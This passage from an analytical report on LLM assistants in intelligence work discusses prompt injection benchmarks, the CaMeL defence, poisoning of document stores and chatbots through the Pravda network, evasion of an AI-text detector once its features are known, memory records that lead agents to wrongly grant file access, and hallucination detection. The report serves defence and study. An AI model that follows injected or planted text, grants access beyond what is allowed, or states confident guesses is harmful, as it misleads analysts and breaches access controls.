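| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |

The detectors blocked most of the attempts on three of the four models, but at least one attempt still succeeded in almost every scenario. They are therefore a large improvement against an attacker who gets one try, but hardly any improvement against one who can try 200 times unnoticed.

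Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because real attackers don't know the exact scenario and risk being noticed. Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards against computer crime had sent about 64% of the requests to that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those may have been the easier ones, since a safeguard had already diverted whatever looked most like hacking.

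The older model's failures are a warning for agencies, which often run older models because updates take time to reach classified networks. In the competition CAISI analysed, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse didn't hold. An adversary gets no feedback from the port assistant, so he can't refine an attack on it. But he could refine one on the newest public model and have good reason to expect it to work on the agency's older one.

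In other settings, defenses now stop nearly every attack. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards in place, no attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded across 110 browser scenarios, though Anthropic's testers had written those attacks against an older model and had not adapted them. The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios and suggested that the problem might be solved there. But a perfect result on one benchmark can miss weaknesses that another finds. The security company PromptArmor, which has an interest in finding attacks, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A buyer who had run only other benchmarks would have concluded that the model was immune. These figures also go out of date quickly. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the card for Fable 5.1's successor in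 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Ranking, marking and detection are all meant to stop the model from following a bad instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep the damage small when a model does follow one. It splits the work between two models, both controlled by an ordinary program.

Suppose the analyst asks the port assistant to summarise last night's messages about a ship called the *Marisol* and draft an email to the port desk. The first model, the planner, receives her request and a list of available tools, but no documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, something like this:

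```
messages = search_store("Marisol", since="yesterday")
summary = reader("Summarise the ship's movements", messages)
draft_email(to="port desk", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The search fetches the messages, including the one with the hidden sentence, and the interpreter stores them under the name `messages` without showing them to the planner.

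On the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores this text as `summary`. If the hidden sentence succeeds completely, the reader may write "send this to the whole division" in its summary. The interpreter still handles the summary only as text, because the list of steps is already written and none of them takes instructions from it.

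The interpreter also keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the summary carries the labels of all the messages it was made from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might allow an email address only if it came from the analyst's request or the staff directory. Another might require that every recipient be allowed to read all the sources used in the email's body. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter stops and asks the analyst. The labels could also record a document's classification.

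These checks are stricter than a sandbox, which limits a program to certain resources. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send secrets in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks what each email contains and where that content came from. The same paper criticises the use of Python, because some of its features make it hard to analyse a program in advance and prove where information can flow. The protection is only as good as the interpreter and the rules, and someone at the agency has to write the rules.

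CaMeL also leaves the content of the summary unprotected. A hidden instruction to omit the *Marisol* could still work, because the reader has to read the messages and the plan uses whatever the reader returns. The email would still go to the intended recipients, but its summary would be inaccurate. Many companies worry most about leaked data, but for analysts a quietly altered summary may be as bad.

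### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL is very good at blocking attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo and measured an attack success rate of 0%.

CaMeL's drawback is that it leaves many tasks unfinished. In the *AgentSys* test, it completed only 29.97% of tasks when nobody was attacking. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reported 59.79% overall, ranging from 25% to 75% across four settings. Differences in the underlying model probably explain part of the gap between the two tests, since a planner that writes better programs should finish more tasks.

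Much of the loss comes from planning without seeing the documents. If the analyst says "read the harbour master's message and look up whatever ships it mentions", the planner can write a loop over the names that the reader finds. If she says "follow up whatever looks important", the right next step depends on what the message contains, so the planner can't choose it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support such tasks. Some have a person make the decision, which makes these tasks possible but gives up the automation.

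CaMeL is slow as well, though estimates differ widely. *AttriGuard* (2026) timed an average task on Gemini at 11 seconds with no defence and 165 seconds with CaMeL. *ToolFence* (2026) reported 6 and 82 seconds on Alibaba's Qwen3-max model. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation* measured an average of only 17 seconds. The first two comparisons come from people presenting rival designs, who have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Delay would matter less for the port assistant's nightly summaries than for an analyst waiting at her desk.

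Most rival designs aim to keep CaMeL's protection with less checking. *ToolFence* draws up a blueprint of expected tool calls, approves any call that matches it without consulting a model, and sends only the exceptions to a separate review. It took 10 seconds a task, compared with 82 for CaMeL. *AttriGuard* is designed to detect whether the user's request or the untrusted text caused a tool call, and takes about three times as long as an unprotected agent. These designs let the agent adjust its plan as it reads, which should let it finish more work, but they also put a model's judgement back into the decision about what is allowed. They would need to undergo a test as harsh as Gray Swan's before an agency could trust them as much as CaMeL.

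*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Model fees for 17 test tasks were $5.40 with CaMeL alone and up to $18.37 with redundant checks. An agency could easily afford that, so the tasks CaMeL can't finish are a more serious obstacle than its fees.

### Can anyone remove the flaw?

David C of the NCSC argues that an LLM only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, which training, marking and detection try to add. He compares an LLM to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with special privileges that someone less privileged tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable" and says its owner should assume that some attacks will work and limit what they can achieve. Where the remaining risk is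 intolerable, he advises against using an LLM at all. OpenAI, despite its commercial incentive to be optimistic, also said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The lack of a built-in boundary rules out a guarantee, but training can still make failures very rare. Fable 5.1's 0.1% failure rate is far lower than those of models two years ago. That may be good enough for a company worried about an email sent to a million inboxes at random, but an intelligence agency faces an attacker who studies the model, chooses the moment and needs to succeed only once. The results of Gray Swan's trained attacker are a better guide to that threat than an average over old attacks, and they support the NCSC's view.

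People who design around the flaw accept the premise but dispute how much follows from it. A database can't distinguish dangerous words either, but parameterised queries made it safe by fixing the command before the user's text arrived. CaMeL does much the same with a plan. The model is still as easy to confuse, but the part that chooses actions never reads the attacker's words. David C largely agrees and recommends safeguards that don't rely on an LLM, citing CaMeL as one of the first major publications of this kind. He also likes a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

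That rule would make the port assistant nearly useless if it applied to the whole system. Almost everything the assistant reads comes from people who should have no privileges on an American classified network, so it could never search the store or draft an email after opening a message. CaMeL applies the rule only to the reader, so the assistant can keep its tools. People still disagree about how much useful work can be planned in advance. Most of the work on nightly summaries and routine emails probably can be. But the agents that the CIA's Michael Ellis expects officers to manage would have to follow leads they find in documents, and nobody has shown how to let an agent do that while keeping CaMeL's protection.

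DARPA has put part of this problem on AI Forge's research list. It wants sandboxes that can enforce limits on an agent's actions and on the movement of information between classification levels, without making the agent too slow to use. Checking every action beforehand may take too long, so one suggestion is to check only high-stakes actions beforehand and audit the rest afterwards. The port assistant, for example, could draft an email without a prior check but would need one before sending it to anyone outside the compartment.

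## How can a model work with false or planted sources?

The manager at the port can mislead the assistant without hiding an instruction in his message, by writing that the *Marisol* sailed on Tuesday when she sailed on Thursday. A detector of injected instructions finds nothing, because the message contains none. CaMeL's checks don't help either, because a summary with the wrong day still goes to the right people. The assistant answers from the text its search retrieves, where a false sentence looks just like a true one.

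Intelligence services were catching planted reports long before they had computers. The assistant makes the problem worse because analysts read its summary instead of the original messages, so they may never see the odd detail that would have made them suspicious.

### Poisoning a document store

The best-known attack that uses planted documents is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) explains that a planted document works only if the search ranks it among the top results for the question and the model uses it in the answer. A few such documents can make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. PoisonedRAG targets questions with one short answer, but *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks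 that bias the viewpoint of an answer or corrupt the model's reasoning.

The agency already puts the port manager's messages into its store. He only has to mention the ship and the dates analysts are likely to ask about, and the search will probably find his message.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often retrieved passages make a model get a question wrong that it had answered correctly without them. The test used 100 factual questions about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages with each question. The accurate passages came from Wikipedia, and an LLM wrote the false ones. The table shows how many of the previously correct answers became wrong.

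| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate | 38% | 42% |
| Two accurate, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One accurate, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

Accurate passages spoiled more than a third of the answers. An automatic search chose them, so some may have been on the right subject without containing the answer. Yigit-Sert also rated the tone of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three accurate ones, so those given with accurate passages can't have averaged more than 0.4, and most were presumably hesitant. The percentages therefore understate the harm done by the false passages, which led the model to state wrong answers firmly.

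Both models are old, and newer ones may handle conflicting passages better. But the test was also easier than the port assistant's work, because the models had already learned the answers, whereas no model learned in training when the *Marisol* sailed. In one of Yigit-Sert's examples, false passages gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 97 billion instead of 86 billion. A false sailing date is the same kind of error, a plausible detail that nothing else in the text contradicts.

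### The Pravda network

Russia may already be trying to poison the sources of public chatbots. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the articles were really meant for AI and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

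NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers responded to this threat by removing the Pravda sites from its training data.

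Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's conclusion. They complained that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts about Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers supported the claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in response to prompts about details that hardly anyone but Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

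*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger study, also found low rates of agreement with Kremlin narratives. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The rate is far higher when researchers look only at data voids, which here are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics, and both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no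 evidence of the capture to presenting it as fact.

These audits reached conflicting results mostly because they addressed different questions. Grooming and data voids also partly overlap as explanations, since a propagandist can fill a void or create one. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes attackers who publish material written for search terms that nobody else is using yet. Reliable publishers also leave voids by accident. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that quality newspapers often charge for access or block AI crawlers, while Russian and Chinese state media are free.

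For most people, the low rates are the relevant ones. Intelligence analysts spend much of their time in data voids, asking about a single village or ship, so GDI's test is closer to their work. But GDI's 70% figure includes answers that attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, which an analyst would want to know. The dangerous answers are those that present the claim as true. By GDI's figures, about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's did so.

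GDI also tried blocking 191 hostile sites. This removed them from almost all of Claude's search results but made no clear difference to how often its answers agreed with the claim. The test covered only 34 matched answers. An intelligence agency has to keep and judge its hostile sources anyway.

### Rating the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long dealt with false or planted sources by using the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the claim. The letters run from A for a completely reliable source to E for an unreliable one, with F when nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1, when other sources confirm the claim, to 5, when it is improbable, with 6 when nobody can judge its truth.

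The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a known liar can tell the truth. Suppose the port manager's intercepted notes have been accurate for years, and analysts grade him B, usually reliable. If he then suspects interception and plants a lie, analysts are more likely to believe it because of that grade. But if the pilots' roster shows that no pilot was on duty on Tuesday, the claim that the *Marisol* sailed that day deserves a 4 or a 5, whoever made it.

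Mochizuki and Noguchi argue that software grading a web page has to consider who published it as well as what it says. They point to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that built more than 700 fake news sites imitating the designs of real ones. Software that looked only at the content of these pages could easily rate them highly.

Judging sources is one of BENGAL's topics. Software could probably help more with the number, which rates the claim, than with the letter, which rates the source, because comparing a claim with everything else in the store is mostly searching. Rating a source is much harder when it depends on whether a man has realised that someone is reading his mail.

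### Weighing reliability during reasoning

A grade only helps if it changes the answer. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, built a system that uses a credibility score at every step of its reasoning. Before any question arrives, an LLM splits each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "*Marisol*, sailed on, Tuesday". Another LLM checks whether the things named exist and whether the relation between them holds, then scores the statement from 0 to 10. When a question arrives, the software ranks the statements by

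R = αΦ + (1 − α)η

Φ is the statement's relevance, meaning how closely it matches the question, η is its credibility, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and both scores run from 0 to 1. A false statement with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.55. A true one with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9 gets 0.80. A search by relevance alone would put the false statement first.

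An LLM then picks a statement from the top of the ranking. The software adds it to the question and ranks the rest again, so each choice can build on the last. The LLM stops when it judges that it has enough statements, and the model writes its answer from them.

Jiang and colleagues tested ReliableRAG on questions that need facts from several documents. On one set of 1,000 questions, a Llama 3 model with ordinary retrieval got 49.9% exactly right, and adding one false document per question cut that to 19.3%. ReliableRAG got 53.4% in what the researchers call the ideal setting, but 40.3% when an LLM evaluator produced the credibility scores. A simpler method, which excludes low-credibility documents, got 38.6%. ReliableRAG beat the simpler method by about four and seven percentage points on two other sets of questions. Accurate credibility scores therefore seem to matter at least as much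 as what the system does with them.

This is a problem for intelligence work. The LLM evaluator can reject the statement that Einstein was the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics because it learned otherwise in training, but it has no such knowledge of the *Marisol*. An agency would have to replace the evaluator's scores with grades from people who know the sources, or with checks against other records.

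### Answering from each document before voting

Voting does not require credibility scores. Software gives the model one document at a time, records its answer for each, and takes the most common answer. A planted document can then change only one vote, however persuasive it is.

Suppose the search returns ten messages, and eight of them give Thursday as the day the *Marisol* sailed while two give Tuesday. If the manager could replace two of the eight with false messages, the vote would be 6 to 4 and Thursday would still win. Replacing three would make it a tie. In general, an answer with *a* votes against *b* survives *k* replaced documents as long as

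k < (a − b)/2

Adding documents can do the same damage as replacing them. If the search always returns ten results, each false message that gets in pushes out another message, which in the worst case is a true one.

Voting requires running the model ten times instead of once, and it can't combine a ship's name from one message with a berth number from another, as ReliableRAG can. The majority can also be wrong when no one is lying, because one harbour pilot who was on board knows more than eight clerks who weren't. Weighting the votes by source grade would help, but the simple guarantee would no longer hold.

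The arithmetic also works only if the documents are independent. Suppose the vote is 8 to 2 for Tuesday, the false day. That lead looks safe against two false documents. But the manager told his clerk, who told the shipping agent, and a local newspaper printed the agent's notice. If six of the eight messages trace back to the manager, Tuesday has only three separate origins against Thursday's two. The lead has fallen from six votes to one, and if one of the three is false, the answer may be wrong.

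In one answer about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, so together they amounted to one claim. The Pravda sites repeat other people's material on a much larger scale. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite research in which models tended to favour the claim that more documents supported, so repeating a lie can sway a model even if it isn't set up to take a vote among its sources.

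The remedy is to count original sources instead of documents. Software can group nearly identical texts, trace attributions such as "according to the ministry" to their source, and count each group once. It should not count the assistant's own earlier summaries. Grouping becomes much harder when someone translates or rewords the copies, which an LLM can now do very cheaply.

### What a detector of machine-written text adds

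A detector of machine-written text may help expose planted sources. If forty supposedly independent local articles all turn out to be machine-written, with the same habits of style, an analyst has reason to suspect a common origin. The BENGAL-funded detector from Pennsylvania is useful here because it lists the features behind each decision. In a test on academic peer reviews, its signs of machine writing included the word "thorough" and double colons after bold headings, while sentences beginning with "I" suggested a human author.

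Dugan and colleagues checked whether these explanations were accurate by having an LLM rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. The more weight the detector gave a feature, the more removing it tended to change the result. This relationship was strong for peer reviews but weaker for general text. In an informal check, about half of the feature descriptions were too broad. An analyst should therefore treat the listed reasons as leads.

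The explanations also help anyone trying to avoid detection. When Dugan and colleagues asked an LLM to make machine-written documents look human, at most 8.7% of them fooled the detector. When they gave it the detector's list of features and repeated the process three times, between 60% and 100% fooled it. The researchers have published their code and models, so an agency would be wise to train its own version and keep the features secret.

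Even a perfect detector would only identify whether a person or an LLM wrote the text. The port authority may use an LLM to draft accurate notices, and the manager can type his lie by hand. If an agency translates intercepts with an LLM, the detector might also flag those translations. Automatically lowering a source's grade based on the detector's result would probably penalize many accurate documents and miss the manager's lie.

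### When hearsay becomes fact

A careful judgement about a source can still be lost when the assistant stores it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied agent memory software that uses an LLM to condense conversations into short facts. One such product, mem0, took a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion and recorded as fact that she had administrator clearance.

Kwon then tested what agents do with such records. Each agent controlled access to files and could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. A user named Alice was allowed only to view files, but the agent's memory contained a false claim that she was an administrator. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted access for each wording of that claim.

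| Phrasing of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests in the test and doesn't measure how cautious each model was. Confident wording mattered far more than the supposed source. Adding "reportedly" gave almost no protection, and four of the five models treated a claim with that word exactly like a flat statement. That is worrying for intelligence work, where reports use the word constantly.

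This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost that status in a conversation the agent never saw. The memory products kept the old fact without indicating its age, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

Labelling the memory "unverified" reduced the errors but left many, and on some models it had no effect. Telling agents not to trust the memory made them pass every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Kwon didn't test Admiralty grades, but a model could ignore a "C4" placed after a confident sentence in retrieved text just as easily as it ignored "unverified". It seems safer to write the doubt into the sentence itself, or to let software act on the grade before the text reaches the model.

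Kwon proposes telling the LLM that writes the memory to preserve the speaker's doubt. When remarks were hedged, this cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10% and raised the share passed to a person from 35% to 70%. Confident statements stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them. The tests were small and used invented scenarios, but the fix is easy to apply, and the port assistant needs something like it for its nightly summaries because later searches will retrieve those summaries.

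Preserving doubt doesn't protect against a liar who writes confidently, as the port manager would. Kwon recommends a second source for such cases. When agents could check the memory against an accurate staff directory, none of the three models tested granted a wrong request or passed one on unnecessarily. At the port, a satellite photograph of the *Marisol*'s berth on Wednesday could provide a similar check. A second intercepted message would help much less, because it might also have come from the manager.

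## How can an analyst tell when the model is making something up?

The port assistant can write a false sentence even when every message it read was true. Suppose last night's messages report that the *Marisol* loaded at berth six and sailed on Thursday, and the summary adds that the ship was carrying machine parts, though no message mentions its cargo. The model hallucinated the cargo, probably because words about cargo often follow words about loading, and the invented sentence looks just like the accurate ones around it.

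In an intelligence report, that breaks rules that exist because of past disasters, though most offices would call it a nuisance. After the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, Congress required in 2004 that someone check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, as the National Intelligence University recounts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned this into standards for all the agencies. *ICD 203* requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgments, both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for saying so. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires a numbered endnote each time a product directly cites a source, and nobody could honestly write one for the parts that came from the machine.

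A model may also learn flaws from genuine reports. The first version of ICD 203 did not define levels of confidence, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies used the term inconsistently. A model fine-tuned on those reports will learn where to write "high confidence" without learning a single meaning for it.

### Contradicting the world or contradicting the text

In an interview with Adams, Dilek Hakkani-Tur of the University of Illinois, one of the leaders of the BENGAL project CEDAR, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination contradicts facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination contradicts the text the model was given. If the messages give Thursday as the sailing day and the summary gives Tuesday, software can catch this faithfulness error by comparing the two. If an analyst asks who owns the *Marisol* and the model names the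 wrong company from memory, software can catch the error this way only if a document in the store names the owner.

A summary can also be faithful to the messages but still false, as when it accurately repeats the port manager's lie. The detail about machine parts is a different problem, because the assistant had no grounds for including it, even though it doesn't contradict the messages and might turn out to be true.

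Models vary a great deal in how they handle missing information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models with 3,000 questions about invented people and things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. A composite score rewarded models for declining or hedging, for avoiding flat false statements, and for stating confidence that matched their accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did very well at finding information that was in a document. Skill at extracting facts is therefore poor evidence that a model will admit when a fact is missing. The study excluded answers that used step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may not apply to models in reasoning mode.

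In long conversations, Hakkani-Tur says, models invent speakers' names, fill gaps with assumptions, and are more likely to agree with an earlier statement if it is attributed to a human. Her team is trying to reduce these errors by attributing earlier remarks to software agents instead, and by condensing conversations into lists of facts. Condensing needs care, because Kwon's tests of agent memory showed that this kind of condensing can easily record a rumour as fact.

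### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training leads models to make false statements and that the usual way of scoring models keeps them doing so. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

Their first argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Any model can serve as a judge of statements: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They prove that

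error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

*V* is the set of valid statements and *E* is the set of plausible false ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it tends to be small after the first stage of training. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often generate false ones.

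A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, as it can the spelling of a plural, so it depends on having seen each birthday often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document was accurate. Intelligence reporting is full of facts that appear once, which is a good reason to keep them in a document store instead of trying to teach them by fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

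Hallucination still isn't inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The second argument is that developers don't end up with more cautious models because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

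"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and declining to answer earns zero. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

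Some tests now measure guessing separately from accuracy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly.

A high hallucination rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false, because the rate is calculated only from the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, while a second answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60. Each gives six false answers, but the first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second a rate of 10%. The rate measures restraint, which an agency should want, but the agency has to consider accuracy too. The test also concerns what a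 model remembers, so it is weak evidence of whether the model will invent a cargo when summarizing supplied messages.

Better scoring helps only to the extent that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that it does so well enough. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help an analyst pick out the errors. In their simulation, a realistic model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring errors down to 5%. The share of right answers discarded fell below 5% only at a ROC-AUC of 0.95, which is better than any method they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

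One proposal is that a model should hedge rather than stay silent, and should use "I am confident" to mean that it would give the same answer if asked again. That would be useful, but ICD 203 bases confidence on the quality of the sources, and a model might give the same answer a hundred times when its only source is one doubtful intercept.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the assistant whether it is certain may not help an analyst spot invented answers. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested four families of open models and found that they tended to report more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. As a test of correctness, reported confidence had a ROC-AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, when guessing would score 0.5. Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. In principle an analyst could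 treat high confidence as a warning sign, but the study's questions included many such traps, and the pattern might not hold for an analyst's ordinary questions.

They also argue that no amount of training can make text alone a reliable guide. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. But a model that sees only the question will respond with the same probabilities in either case, so it can't reliably do both. Retrieval gives the model more information to use. But if checking an answer takes too much work, a trainer will reward a true answer and a convincing invention equally, so the model doesn't learn to tell them apart. The argument is weaker for the port assistant's summaries, where checking a statement may only require opening a message.

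The model's uncertainty over each token as it wrote was a better signal, scoring 0.757. However, it failed on citations because the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones. An agency that needs an endnote for every source therefore can't rely on it.

### Asking the same question again

Asking the model the same question several times is often a better way to spot a made-up answer than asking how confident it is. If the messages don't mention the *Marisol*'s cargo, one run may produce machine parts, another timber and another grain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this variation.

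Their software asks the model the same question ten times. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each one implies the other. "She sailed on Thursday" and "Thursday was the day the *Marisol* left" go into one group, though they share few words. Finally it calculates

H = −Σ p ln p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so *H* is about 0.90. Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

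Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. A measure based on exact wording scored 0.69 because it counted different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty. Semantic entropy sometimes makes mistakes too. In one case, one answer gave a year and another gave a full date in that year, and the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

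For longer text, the software splits a passage into single claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It asks the model those questions several times and compares the answers with the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written, and it identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The version they used needs only the model's text, so it also works on proprietary models. The port assistant could run this check overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

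The result depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how likely a model is to choose a token other than the most probable one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a test of models that predict events, agreement between answers fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature reached about 1.6. An agency therefore can't choose a threshold at one temperature and use it at another. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that tuning the temperature improved semantic entropy and worked better than more complicated corrections.

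### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Too Consistent to Detect* by testing detectors on four models with trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. In the table below, a probe is a small network trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. The probe results come from question sets it had not trained on.

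| Detector | ROC-AUC on errors that vary | ROC-AUC on errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times, was mostly worse than guessing at detecting errors when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. It rated those answers as safer than many correct ones. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but repeated the same wrong answer about as often or slightly more. The mistakes that remain as models improve may therefore be the ones semantic entropy is worst at detecting.

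A second model can help detect made-up answers because different models tend to make different mistakes. When a 14-billion-parameter model made a self-consistent error, giving the same wrong answer repeatedly, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The second model processes the first one's answer, and a probe examines the second model's internal activity. In one comparison, a probe on a large second model alone did better than a probe on the model that wrote the answer. An agency could therefore use an open-weight model to check a proprietary one whose internal activity it can't see.

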